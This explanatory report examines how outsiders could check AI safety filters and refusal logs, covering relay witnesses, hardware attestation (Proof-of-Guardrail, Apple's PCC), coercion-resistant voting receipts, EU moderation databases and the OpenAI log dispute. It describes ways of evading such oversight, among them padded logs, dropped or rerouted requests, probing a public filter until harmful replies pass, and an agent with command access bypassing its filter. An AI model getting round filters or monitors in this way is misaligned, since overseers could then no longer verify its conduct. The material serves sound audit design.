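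The relay also cannot verify that a request came from a real customer. If the operator's staff padded the log with forbidden requests of their own, the relay would correctly confirm that those requests had arrived. WhatsApp requires anonymous credentials to show that requests come from its genuine app, and PPC Land reports that each credential works only a limited number of times. Such credentials could limit padding if an independent body issued them, but an operator that issued its own could give itself more.

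#### Cost

Oblivious HTTP turns each request into at least two and adds encryption work and delay. Thomson and Wood cite a study of a similar system in which placing relays close to the servers was the most effective way to limit the delay. The relay would also need durable storage and reliable service, since an outage could block users or leave requests uncounted.

Storage for the audit record would be manageable. If the hashes, times and signatures took 200 bytes per request, a service with a billion requests a day would need about 200 gigabytes a day. The relay would need far more capacity to carry the messages, 20 terabytes a day at an assumed 20 kilobytes per exchange, and images or long documents would add to that. The relay's records would also reveal who used the service and when, which could put some users at risk.

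The witness has to relay the request itself to rule out false complaints. A witness that received only a hash would need far fewer resources, because the user could send the request straight to the operator. But a user could then register a hash, send no request and accuse the operator of dropping it.

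## Proof-of-Guardrail: hardware evidence that a safety filter ran

A relay can record that a request reached the operator and that a reply came back, but not whether the operator's safety filter checked them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using special hardware to provide evidence that the filter ran.

Proof-of-Guardrail, released in March, is for developers who put AI agents online, for example as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. A developer may say that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks everything the agent writes, but users see only the replies, so they can't tell whether the developer skipped the filter or weakened it. The developer may also want to keep the agent's instructions secret, so the proof has to show that the promised filter ran, without revealing those instructions.

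### How the hardware signs a reply

Like IMMACULATE's prototype, the system uses an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which protects a program from the rest of the computer. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there. Proof-of-Guardrail uses it in four steps:

1. The developer loads a program that contains the public filter and its settings. The hardware computes a hash of this program, called the measurement. The developer then adds the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
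2. A user sends a request. The program passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter, then hashes the request together with the final reply.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the hash with a key that the developer can't reach. Certificates link this key to the chip maker or cloud company.
4. The user's software computes the measurement from the published code and hashes its own copy of the request and reply. It checks that both results match the signed statement.

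The measurement no longer matches if the developer changes one line of the filter, and neither does the hash if they edit the reply afterwards. A matching measurement is informative only if someone the user trusts has read the published code and confirmed that it always runs the filter before requesting a signature.

An attestation takes about 100 milliseconds to produce and about 5 milliseconds to check, so one can accompany every reply, unlike IMMACULATE's much slower proofs.

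### A trial with a chat agent

Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, a free AI agent program, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves on Amazon's cloud service. They tried two filters, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that searches the web to check factual claims.

The researchers then tampered with the system, changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100. The user's check caught every change. A missed change would have meant a broken hash or signature, so the trials mainly confirm that the researchers assembled the system correctly. The researchers did not test the easier attack of answering from a computer outside the enclave.

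The enclave slowed the filters and the agent by about 25% to 38%. In the Llama Guard test, writing a reply took 2.8 seconds on average instead of 2.1, and filtering took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.4. The computer cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small one that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. Most of the increase came from having to hold the filter's whole software environment in memory. The difference is about $130 a month for a single bot running all the time. A large operator already rents or owns powerful machines, so its costs would probably rise by a much smaller factor.

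### What a valid proof leaves open

Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 59% of its warnings were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. The missed items and false alarms could all have come with valid attestations. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful replies against it in private until some get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that passes its filter, presents a valid proof and still misleads users with false advice. They recommend that users insist on filters that researchers consider best practice. They also recommend limiting the private agent to instructions that can't run as code, because an agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter.

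The private agent can refuse a request that the filter would have allowed, and the attestation will still be valid because its hash covers the request and the reply but not the filter's verdict. A developer could therefore blame the filter for the agent's own refusals. Adding the verdict to the hash would let a user distinguish the filter's refusals from the agent's.

The Telegram version left even the request out of the hash. The omission matters little for a long, specific answer, but a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits almost any request. A developer could present an attestation for that sentence as evidence about a request the filter never saw. Preventing this would require the hash to include the request and a fresh random number from the user's software.

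Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave. The enclave program sent it text through another company's interface and received a verdict, so the attestation covers the program but not the model. The program can check that it has reached the genuine outside service, but users have to decide whether to trust that service to run the right model.

A large operator could run the filter inside the enclave but might not want to publish it, since attackers could then study it. The operator could instead let an auditor examine the filter in confidence and publish the measurement. Users would then have to trust the auditor, which Jin and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

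### Apple's public log of server software

Apple already uses attestation on a large scale. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple built PCC to protect users' privacy, not to account for refusals, but the company also has to convince outsiders of what software its servers run.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a transparency log of measurements of all the code running on these servers. Before sending a request, a device checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it. By contrast, a user of the Telegram bot learns whether the filter ran only after the reply.

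Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. Outsiders may have to wait up to three months to examine a release that is already in use. They can then check whether it matches the measurement in the log.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac in a simulated server, where they can modify it and test it with demonstration models. Apple has also released the source code of some important components and offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. An outside researcher received $150,000 for reporting a flaw that could have exposed sensitive data, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) names the release in which Apple fixed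 it. A server running an earlier release could still have passed attestation, because the flaw was in the approved software.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the published source code is what Apple runs. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that nobody outside Apple can compile the source into an identical copy of the finished software. They also found that the server behaved differently from the published code, which checks the digital signature on each request's access token. When they overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still processed the request, so the check appeared to be switched off. They reported their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the checks unchanged, according to slides they presented in June.

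An AI operator could likewise publish a strict filter and disable it with a setting. An attestation would expose this only if it covered both the code and the settings, as Proof-of-Guardrail's does.

A log entry also doesn't establish what a program does. For *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of PCC with two photo-processing programs, both listed in its log. The user's software accepted both programs, and they returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs. But one secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of each photograph almost perfectly.

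The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and the researchers wrote the log themselves, so it is not evidence that Apple keeps such data. Someone who inspected the second program might well have noticed the extra code, but a device that checks only whether a program is in the log would not detect it. Such a device would also accept a filter with a hidden list of exempt accounts, until somebody found the list.

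Apple has also commissioned outside audits of how it sets up and protects the servers, but it says the auditors did not evaluate the performance or integrity of its AI services.

### A proof for each reply, but no total

A service might receive 1,000 requests, handle 900 in an enclave with the declared filter, drop 40 before they reach the enclave, and send 60 to an ordinary server with no filter. The operator might then publish all the attestations it has.

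| What happened | Requests | What the user has | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave handled the request | 900 | A reply with a valid attestation | 900 valid attestations |
| The operator dropped the request | 40 | An error message or nothing | Nothing |
| Another server answered | 60 | A reply without an attestation | Nothing |

The 900 users have good evidence about their own replies. The other 100 can notice that they have no attestation if they expected one and their software checks for it. Some of the 60 may have wanted an unfiltered answer and so would have no reason to complain. An outsider who counts the attestations gets 900, the same number as if the service had received only 900 requests.

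Attestation doesn't stop padding or reruns either. The operator's own staff could send forbidden requests, and the hardware would sign a genuine refusal for each one. The operator could also discard any attestation it didn't like and run again.

A counter inside the enclave could reveal discarded attestations as gaps in the numbering, much like the numbered entries in Emirdag's draft. But the operator could start a second enclave with its own counter and not disclose it.

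PCC makes it harder to use another server, because Apple's devices encrypt requests so that unapproved servers can't read them. Apple's equipment outside the protected servers can still drop a request. PCC also deletes each request after answering it and has no general-purpose log, so an auditor couldn't later review individual refusals. The published software could perhaps report a total number of refusals, since it already allows preselected statistics to leave the server.

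The access tokens may not give a reliable count of requests. Apple issues the tokens, and although each request is supposed to use up a one-time token, Dittmar and colleagues managed to use a single token between two and five times. A count of tokens could therefore be lower than the number of requests.

Users can keep some evidence themselves. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Reports*, quotes the Mac writer Howard Oakley on a report that Apple users can export from their devices. It covers the last 15 minutes or seven days of AI use and typically consists mostly of attestations from PCC servers. An auditor who collected these reports from many volunteers could check which software had handled their requests. She would still have only a sample, drawn from people who had turned the feature on, and Apple's own software would have written the reports.

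### Who vouches for the hardware

Attestation doesn't provide software independence, which in elections means that an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. If the approved program for the scanner in Preston had contained a bug that turned votes for Smith into votes for Jones, an attestation could still have confirmed that the scanner was running that program. The paper ballots would have shown the true votes whatever program the scanner ran.

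With an attestation, users can check which program the operator is running instead of taking the operator's word for it, but they still have to trust that program, the chip maker and often a cloud company. Jin and colleagues explicitly trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. If Amazon signed a false measurement, the user's check would not detect it. Trusting Amazon may be reasonable for a small developer's Telegram bot, because Amazon has little to gain from lying on the developer's behalf.

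Hardware evidence is less reassuring when the operator makes the hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) originally ran only on Apple's own chips, so Apple made the devices that signed the evidence about its own service. Google describes a similar arrangement for Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on processors it designs. For the first release, Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and planned to add further attestation later.

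In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components capable of leaking user data rely on at least two independent vendors for attestation. In principle, this prevents a dishonest vendor from vouching for false software on its own. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. But Husain and Nguyen point out that users now have to trust more companies, along with their internal software and supply chains.

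Anyone who obtained a signing key could produce an attestation for a filter that never ran. In 2025, researchers with physical access to Intel and AMD machines extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys (The Hacker News, 2025). An operator has that kind of access to every server in its own data centre.

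## Coercion-resistant voting and the danger of receipts for AI users

Relay receipts, signed outcomes and attestations would help an AI user prove what happened to her request, but she could also be forced to prove it to a violent partner, an employer or a prosecutor. Election researchers treat such proof as a danger in itself. Bernhard and colleagues say that voters should be unable to prove how they voted "even if they wish to do so". A voter who can prove her vote can do so for money or under threat, and a buyer who can't check a vote has little reason to pay for it.

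*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of 150 people in a Boston park. About 26% said they or someone they knew had experienced voter coercion or vote buying. They named family members most often, and some described spouses who watched their partners vote and dictated their choices. Because the question also covered acquaintances, the figure doesn't measure the share of voters who face coercion.

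### Three levels of protection

Ballot secrecy means that an election reveals nothing about anyone's vote beyond what the results imply. Encryption can hide a vote from an onlooker, but not from someone who gives the voter orders. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes a coercer who himself encrypts a vote for Jones, so he knows what it contains, then hands it to the voter to cast and checks that it appears on the public list.

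Receipt-freeness means that a voter can't prove to a coercer how she voted, even if she breaks the rules to help him. But a coercer may not need to know her choice. He can order her not to vote, then check the list of people who voted. He can make her fill in her ballot at random, which helps his party if her district favours the other one. Or he can demand her private key and vote in her place.

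Coercion resistance covers these attacks too. It lets the voter vote freely and keeps the coercer from telling whether she obeyed. No system can provide it in every situation. If a coercer tells one voter to abstain and knows that the other hundred will all vote, a total of 101 votes reveals that she disobeyed.

### Fake credentials

The 2005 scheme lets a coerced voter hand over a credential that doesn't work. It has five steps:

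1. At registration, the registrar gives each voter a secret random string, her credential, through a channel that the coercer can't observe. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy beside her name.
2. To vote, she encrypts her choice and her credential and posts both on a public board without her name.
3. Officials compare the encrypted credentials on the ballots in pairs. The test shows whether two credentials are the same but not what they are, so officials can keep one ballot for each.
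4. Several servers shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots, then do the same to the published list of credentials. Nobody can now trace an item back to its original place.
5. Officials discard every ballot whose credential doesn't match one on the list, then decrypt and count the other votes.

A coerced voter makes up a random string and says it is her credential. The coercer uses it to vote for Jones and sees his ballot on the board. Later, from a library computer, she votes for Smith with her real credential. Officials discard the coercer's ballot. Anyone can check that they followed the rules, but the shuffle hides which ballots they discarded.

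The coercer learns how many ballots officials discarded for bad credentials. If he cast one ballot and they discarded none, he knows the voter gave him her real credential. If they discarded 40, he can't tell whether his was among them unless he knows how many fake ballots other people cast. The scheme therefore needs some harmless fake ballots, which officials or outsiders can add.

The step that removes duplicates leaks more. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang, in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, consider an election in which Smith's supporters always vote twice and Jones's supporters vote once. If 400 people support Smith, officials remove 400 duplicates and Smith gets 400 votes. Now suppose a coercer tells Alice to vote for Jones, but she secretly casts one vote for Smith. Smith gets 401 votes with only 400 duplicates, which reveals that she disobeyed. The example is deliberately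 extreme, but any link between voting twice and preferring a candidate gives the coercer some information. Cortier and colleagues say the problem had escaped notice partly because the formal definition of coercion resistance was too weak. Their own version of the system does the sorting under encryption and reveals only the total number of ballots and the number of invalid ones.

Comparing ballots in pairs is also slow. A thousand ballots make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion.

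### Real and fake credentials from a booth

Voters in the 2005 scheme have to trust the registrar, because a dishonest one could give everybody fake credentials, keep the real ones and cast everyone's votes. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) describes a registration system that lets a voter check that her credential is real without giving her a way to prove it to anyone else.

The voter registers in person and enters a booth with a kiosk and a supply of envelopes, each printed with a random code. To make the real credential, the kiosk first prints a commitment. The voter then picks an envelope and scans its code as a challenge, and the kiosk prints its response. To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints everything at once.

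As in ElectionGuard, the order matters, because a kiosk that already has the challenge can produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. The real and fake credentials therefore both contain a proof that looks valid. Only the voter knows the order in which the kiosk printed the parts, and she marks the real credential to recognise it later. She can give a fake to her husband or sell it. If she fears he will search her as she leaves, an optional feature lets her delegate her real vote, for example to a political party, and leave with only fakes.

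In the Boston study, 120 of the 150 participants learned about fake credentials, and 96% of those 120 understood what fakes were for. Ninety-two made at least one fake, and nine of them failed to vote with their real credential. One had thrown it away. The other eight had marked theirs clearly, and the researchers could not establish why they made the mistake. About 53% of participants said they would make fakes in a real election. If a tenth of those voters made the same mistake, roughly 5% of all votes would not count, and the voters would not know. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common coercion is, which the study doesn't show.

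The study also included a rigged kiosk that asked for the envelope too early and issued only fakes. Of 30 people who had seen a video warning of this trick, 47% reported it to the researcher, compared with 10% of 30 who had seen a video without the warning. If voters react independently, a kiosk that cheated ten people would go unreported about 35% of the time without the warning and about 0.2% of the time with it.

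In an earlier test, more than 90% of participants did not understand how the fake votes worked, according to Krips and Willemson in *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems*. The much better result in Boston came from a single session of about half an hour that began with an instructional video, so it doesn't show whether voters would still know which credential was real a year later.

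### Voting again, as in Estonia

Estonia uses a simpler method. An online voter can vote again, and the new vote replaces the old one, so a coerced voter can correct her vote once she is alone. A paper vote cancels an online vote. When Krips and Willemson wrote, online voting ended two hours before the polling stations closed on the last day of advance voting, which gave coerced voters a last chance to vote on paper, though this was little help to those who lived far from a polling station.

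The method fails if the coercer stays until voting ends or keeps the voter's identity card, and a husband can easily do either. Loki, a 2024 system, tried to solve this by having voters attach a hidden list of which earlier votes they had cast freely. The server ignores any ballot with a wrong list. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) found that a coercer could guess the right list, especially early in the election, when few lists are possible.

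They also proved that a large class of voting systems, including all the well-known designs, can't resist last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities already share a secret. Without that secret, a coercer who controls the voter's last ballot can do anything the voter can, and the server can't tell them apart. Fake credentials work because the voter keeps something secret from the coercer.

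### What the published result gives away

An election result can expose a voter even when the count is perfect. Suppose a coercer tries to help Jones by ordering Smith's supporters to vote for an unpopular third candidate. If that candidate gets no votes, the coercer knows that everyone disobeyed.

Long ballots make it easier to coerce voters. If voters rank eight candidates, there are 5,040 possible rankings with the coercer's candidate first. The coercer can assign each voter a different one and look for it when officials publish the ballots. This is called the Italian attack, after a practice once common in Sicily.

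*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) proposes leaving some votes unopened. Officials decrypt ballots in random order and stop when the chance of naming the wrong winner is below a chosen limit. If they open 3,000 of 10,000 ballots and the ranking a coercer assigned to a voter doesn't appear, the voter can say that it must be among the other 7,000. The coercer can't refute this, because an obedient voter's ballot would also be missing seven times out of ten.

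Jamroga and colleagues say that each ballot has an equal chance of being opened, in answer to people who may object that an election should count every vote. The method usually needs larger samples than an ordinary risk-limiting audit because there is no reported result to test. In a close race, too few ballots would stay unopened to protect anybody.

### Discarded ballots and complete logs

A log of AI requests can't copy the way elections discard votes cast with fake credentials. If officials receive 1,000 ballots and discard 40, they can prove that none of the 40 had a credential on the registered list, without revealing who cast them. An AI operator that removed 40 of 1,000 requests to protect coerced users would have no such list to justify its choices, and could have removed the requests that got dangerous answers.

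Adding harmless dummy requests to a log would hide some users' activity, but it would also inflate the total. An election removes fake ballots during the count, whereas an auditor would have no independent way to subtract the dummy requests. A complete log therefore has to keep an entry for every request and protect people by limiting what each entry reveals.

### A receipt in the wrong hands

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband, and her app stores a signed receipt with the full text of the conversation. She deletes the conversation, but her husband finds the receipt. An employer who suspects an employee of drafting a complaint to a safety regulator could demand the employee's receipts. A prosecutor could use a receipt as evidence that a suspect had asked about an illegal medicine.

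The husband would probably believe an unsigned copy, so the signature makes little difference to him. His wife is harmed because a record survived after she deleted the chat. The signature matters more to the prosecutor because it keeps the suspect from credibly claiming that somebody invented the text, although it doesn't prove who was holding the phone.

A receipt can be dangerous even if it omits the text of the conversation. If a husband has forbidden his wife to use the chatbot, a receipt that shows only a time is enough to reveal that she disobeyed. A coercer can do the same in an election by ordering a voter to stay at home and then checking who voted.

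### Guessing a prompt from its hash

Kamimura's proposed refusal log stores a plain hash of each prompt, so anyone with access to the log can hash a guess and look for a match. Suppose the husband gets access to such a log and tries some likely questions. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| Guess | Hash of the guess | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| how do i get a divorce | 3be8… | No |
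| how do i find a women's shelter | d172… | No |
| how do i get a restraining order | 9c41… | Yes |

The match shows him that someone sent exactly those words. If the entry also has a timestamp from when he knows his wife was online, he can be fairly sure she sent them.

A computer can recover a predictable prompt from its hash in the log by testing every possibility. Suppose a company's help bot receives prompts that consist of a five-digit staff number and one of 200 standard questions. There are 20 million possible prompts, and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in two seconds. A long, personal message is much harder to guess word for word, but someone who already has a copy can use the log to confirm that the user sent it.

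The remedy is to store a commitment, which includes a random number called a salt, instead of a plain hash. With a 128-bit salt, the husband would have to try about 3 × 10^38 numbers for each guess, which would take the same computer about 10^24 years. The salt has to be secret and different for every request. If the operator used one salt for everybody, anyone who learned it could go back to guessing.

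The user can later prove to a regulator what the entry records by revealing the prompt and the salt. But if her phone stores both, her husband can use them to check the entry too. Her software could delete the salt, but a coercer who expects to see it may punish her if it is missing. If the software always deleted the salt after a fixed time, such as 30 days, she would have a believable excuse. The operator would also have to delete its copies of the prompt and the salt, so auditors would need to choose and read their sample before the deletion.

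A salt hides only the prompt. If the entry also shows the time and the category of the refused request, such as "self-harm", a husband who knows when his wife was online doesn't need to guess her prompt. A public version could show only the day and omit the category, while auditors could see the exact time and category in confidence.

### How AI users differ from voters

Officials in a well-designed election can't link a decrypted vote to the person who cast it, but an AI operator usually sees both the request and the account that sent it. Denying the user a receipt therefore wouldn't protect her from anyone who can obtain the operator's records. It would help against people who can search her phone but have no power over the operator, such as most violent partners.

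Unlike a voter who misses an election, an AI user can also ask later. A woman who couldn't ask tonight because her husband was watching can ask tomorrow. But asking again adds another entry to the log, whereas a second vote in Estonia cancels the first.

The strongest reason to treat votes and AI requests differently is that votes produce a collective result. A voter who sells her vote affects everyone, so election rules can't leave secrecy up to her. A receipt for an AI request mainly endangers the user and anyone she mentions, and she may need it to complain about a wrongful refusal, so it is reasonable to let her choose whether to have one.

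If receipts are optional, a husband or an employer can insist that a user turn them on. People who got a model's help with a weapon will leave them off, so voluntary receipts can't replace a complete log. A sensible default would be to log every request under a salted hash and give readable receipts only to users who ask for them.

### Safer kinds of receipt

The operator could limit what a receipt reveals, whom it convinces or who holds it. The table compares three such designs with an ordinary signed copy.

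| Kind of receipt | A husband who takes her phone | A regulator who receives her complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Signed copy of the exchange | Can read it and prove it to others | Can read it and prove it to others |
| Proof for the regulator only | Can read it but can't prove it to others | Can rely on it but can't prove it to others |
| Receipt without content | Sees that she used the service | Can check that the log has an entry, but not whether the refusal was right |
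| Receipt held by a third party | Finds nothing unless he can log in as her | Can read it when the third party releases it |

A designated verifier proof convinces only one chosen party. In the 2005 voting scheme, such a proof could assure a voter that her credential is real. For an AI receipt, the operator would prove that either the record is genuine or the prover knows the regulator's private key. The regulator knows it didn't make the proof, so it can conclude that the record is genuine. Nobody else can rule out that the regulator made the proof.

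This would help against a prosecutor who needed evidence for a court, as long as the regulator hadn't confirmed the record. It would do little against a husband, who could still read the text and wouldn't care about the mathematics. It would also weaken the regulator's public case against the operator, because outsiders would have to take the regulator's word that the proof was genuine.

Selene, a voting system that Jamroga and colleagues use as an example, goes further and lets the voter lie to a coercer. She finds her vote on the public list by a secret tracking number, and she can pretend that her number is one listed beside the vote the coercer wanted. An AI user with a similar tool could show her husband a harmless prompt that appears to match the log entry for her real one. But a regulator would then have no reason to believe the prompt she showed it, unless the operator supplied separate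 proof. Krips and Willemson also warn that a coercer could recognize the message containing the voter's real information by its sender's address or time of arrival.

A receipt without content could consist of a salted hash and a date, with the salt kept somewhere other than the user's phone. The user could use this receipt to show that the operator had left a request out of its log. To show that the operator had wrongly refused the request, she would have to recover the salt and reveal what she had asked.

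Giving receipts to a third party, such as an ombudsman, would keep them off a user's phone. The third party could release a receipt only after speaking to the user alone, much as a voter registers alone in a booth. But it would hold many people's private questions, which would attract hackers and legal demands. It could encrypt the receipts and split the key among several organisations, like ElectionGuard's guardians, but users would lose their evidence if too many of them lost their shares of the key.

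## Records that platforms hand to researchers, courts and regulators

If neither users nor an ombudsman hold receipts, outsiders have to ask the company for its records to learn how its service treated other people. Facebook has given such records to academics, EU law requires large platforms to publish them, and a court ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations. In each case, the company created the records, and the recipients had to work out whether anything was missing.

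### Half of Facebook's American users

Facebook and the research consortium Social Science One gave academics a dataset of every web address that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks and shares. Researchers used it for two years, often to study misinformation.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the dataset included only about half of Facebook's American users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook blamed a "technical error", according to Tech Newsday's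 *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*. Some researchers said they had lost months of work.

One team had already seen a symptom of the error without knowing its cause. In July 2021 it published a comparison of Facebook's dataset with a representative sample from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset for December 2018, but 7% in Nielsen's sample for the same links. The difference could have had an innocent explanation, such as how each source treated phones and desktop computers. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* that Facebook's figure fell to 7% when the company supplied corrected data. The missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the others, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes a deliberate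 omission unlikely.

Giglietto found the gap by comparing two of Facebook's own records, which would have agreed if Facebook had left the same users out of both. The news site The Markup had a more independent source, a panel of Facebook users who shared their feeds with it. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compared Facebook's published ranking of the most widely seen websites with the panel's data and found a similar top 20. A panel of AI users could check an operator's overall refusal rate in the same way, but it would probably be too small to include a dangerous answer that one user in a million receives.

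### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must explain each restriction they place on a user's content or account. Since September 2023 they have sent these explanations, called statements of reasons, to a public database. The largest platforms must also publish regular reports with totals. The database and the reports should describe the same events, so outsiders can compare them.

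In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Facebook wrote in its own report that it removed millions of posts and accounts every day, mostly automatically, yet neither Facebook nor Instagram had marked any action in the database as fully automated. X described in its report software that sometimes acted without human review, but declared in every statement it submitted that no automation was involved.

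Some of the contradictions may have come from misunderstandings. Facebook's owner, Meta, has people check the accuracy of its software and may have thought this ruled out the label "fully automated". Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities approve to report illegal content, before any authority had approved one. It seems to have confused the official scheme with its own programme of the same name.

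The European Commission later introduced standard templates for the platforms' reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements from the same months. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content or accounts that broke its rules. YouTube's figures exclude advertisements.

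| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
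| X | None | 20.87 million |

For every such action that YouTube entered in the database, it reported about 176 elsewhere. But the database sometimes lists more actions than a platform's report. Snapchat entered 1,755,538 actions in the database that it took after members of the public reported illegal content, and 2,961 in its report.

X's database entries were also odd because nearly all of the roughly 220,000 statements concerned synthetic media. X said it had dealt with practically all of this content without automation on the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X's own report was much more detailed and consistent, which suggests that separate teams prepared the report and the database entries.

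The comparison can't establish which record is right. Platforms may have counted different things, used different dates or read the rules differently. The comparison also can't reveal an action that a platform left out of both records. Trujillo and colleagues report that *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, a 2025 paper, proposes checking both records against the platforms' internal data.

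The database also leaves out the restricted content, so a reader can't judge whether a decision was right. It has no entries for posts that a platform left alone, and Trujillo and colleagues noted in 2023 that none of the eight platforms publishes how many posts users make, so nobody can calculate what share of posts a platform restricts. A similar database for AI services would list refusals without the total number of requests, and it would leave out any dangerous answers the model gave.

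Platforms' figures for the accuracy of their filters are also hard to interpret. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had a recall of 0.15%, which would mean it missed nearly everything it should have caught. It reported 99.96% for advertisements. Without seeing the underlying decisions, an outsider can't tell whether the first number results from a very poor filter or an unusual way of counting.

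### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations followed. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. The best evidence was in the conversation logs, which only OpenAI had.

The two sides first had to agree on a sample. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the news organisations had proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, and the news organisations asked the court for 120 million before accepting 20 million. OpenAI supplied metadata, which describes conversations without giving their text, and in August 2025 the news organisations used it to choose nearly 20 million conversations. OpenAI then retrieved them and removed identifying details.

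The news organisations chose conversations from a list and OpenAI retrieved them, much as ballot auditors choose numbers from a manifest and election officials fetch the paper ballots. This division of work keeps the company from picking only harmless conversations. But OpenAI also wrote the list, so the news organisations could not choose a conversation that was missing from it.

#### Who may read the sample

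The next dispute was over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to search for conversations related to the news organisations' work and produce only those. The news organisations had themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI argued that the rest could include intimate letters, questions about immigration status and details of people's finances. Removing names doesn't necessarily make such conversations anonymous, because people describe their own lives in them.

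In an order dated November 7, 2025, Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, told OpenAI to produce the full sample of 20 million chat logs (Wang, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein thought Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy. Wang had relied on the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order protecting confidential material.

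An auditor of refusals would face the same conflict. If the operator gave her only the entries its software had labelled dangerous, she could check those labels but would never see the dangerous requests the software had missed. To find those, she would have to read a sample of all the entries, most of which would be private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

#### Allegations of missing logs

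Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Later logs would have been poor evidence of what ChatGPT did before the filter. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes Wang's finding that an OpenAI witness had not been properly prepared, and that the objections and the witness's answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" fair questioning.

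The news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI that July. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that the deletions continued after the court had ordered OpenAI to preserve the material. They also allege that OpenAI substituted other conversations for millions that they had selected, and blacked out so much of the sample that it was "unusable".

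These are one side's claims. In its 2025 filing, OpenAI said it compressed old conversations because there were so many, and denied ever agreeing to hand over the whole sample. The company didn't immediately comment on the July motion (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). On November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright case needed a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

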